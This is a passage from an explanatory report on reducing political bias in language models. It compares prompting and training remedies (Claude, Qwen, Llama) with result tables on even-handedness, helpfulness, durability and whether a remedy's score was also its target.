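| Claude Opus 4.7, no system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
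| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |

The prompt made Claude's rhetoric more symmetrical and its answers less helpful by about the same amount. This comparison cannot establish Phan and colleagues' conclusion that prompting cannot replace training, because Claude had already been through Anthropic's training for even-handedness and nobody tried the prompt on Qwen. A prompt that asked for full help as well as symmetry might also have done better.

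Two other experiments compared prompting and training on the same models, and neither found a clear advantage for training. In Panchagnula and colleagues' experiment, preference training scored slightly lower than the reasoning prompt, 3.98 against 4.16. This result depended on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 4.86 with the prompt and 3.08 after training. Without that model, training would have scored higher than the prompt, 4.21 against 3.98.

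Lai and colleagues also used preference training, this time to discourage models from repeating slanted facts. They used 500 of their questions to compare this training with a brief instruction to be neutral.

| Model and remedy | Unslanted facts covered | Slanted facts as a share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no remedy | 44.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, neutrality instruction | 43.7% | 6.7% |
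| Llama 2 7B, preference training | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, no remedy | 54.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, neutrality instruction | 42.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, preference training | 20.6% | 2.4% |

Preference training cut the slanted share by at least two thirds, but the answers also lost half or more of their useful content. Lai and colleagues conclude that the models became more neutral mainly by saying less. But the proportion of each side's slanted facts that appeared in the answers rose after training, which was meant to lower it. If shorter answers repeated as many slanted facts as before, the slanted share should have risen too. The loss of content is therefore better established than the reduction in slant.

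Consistency training avoided this loss on its own test, probably because it also rewarded helpfulness. The choice of reward may matter more than whether developers use prompting or training to reduce bias.

### Durability, cost and the choice of score

| Remedy | How long it lasts | Main cost | Was the score also the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied arguments | One conversation | Finding balanced sources for each question | No, but the score did not measure slant |
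| Self-correction | One answer | Two extra passes per answer | Largely, since the audit looks for the faults that the judge penalises |
| Neutrality system prompt | While the operator keeps it | A little extra text per conversation | No, in the Claude test |
| Preference training for fewer slanted facts | Until further training changes it | Access to the weights and paired answers | Partly, and the targeted score got worse |
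| Consistency training | Until further training changes it | Access to the weights, about 1,000 prompts and a strong judge | Yes for the two main metrics, no for the life-valuation and policy tests |

The effect of training lasts longer than that of a prompt, but later training can undo it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.0% on Anthropic's even-handedness test when instructed to be unbiased. A version fine-tuned on politically slanted articles scored 49.8%. Labelling each training article with its slant, then asking for unbiased answers, raised the score to 64.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. A company that adapts a neutral model to its own documents should therefore test it for slant again.

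Developers can also combine the two approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed and then adds neutrality instructions to every conversation on Claude.ai. In an earlier post, Anthropic said that the system prompt could make a substantial difference but was "not a foolproof method".

A remedy can also improve a score without making answers fairer, particularly if it was designed to improve that score. Phan and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, which guards against one model's quirks. This is a weaker check on the definition of bias, because both judges used the same list of techniques. LLM judges also produced the main scores for self-correction and both kinds of training. Of the remedies covered here, only instructions to be neutral or balanced have been tested with ratings from thousands of ordinary readers.
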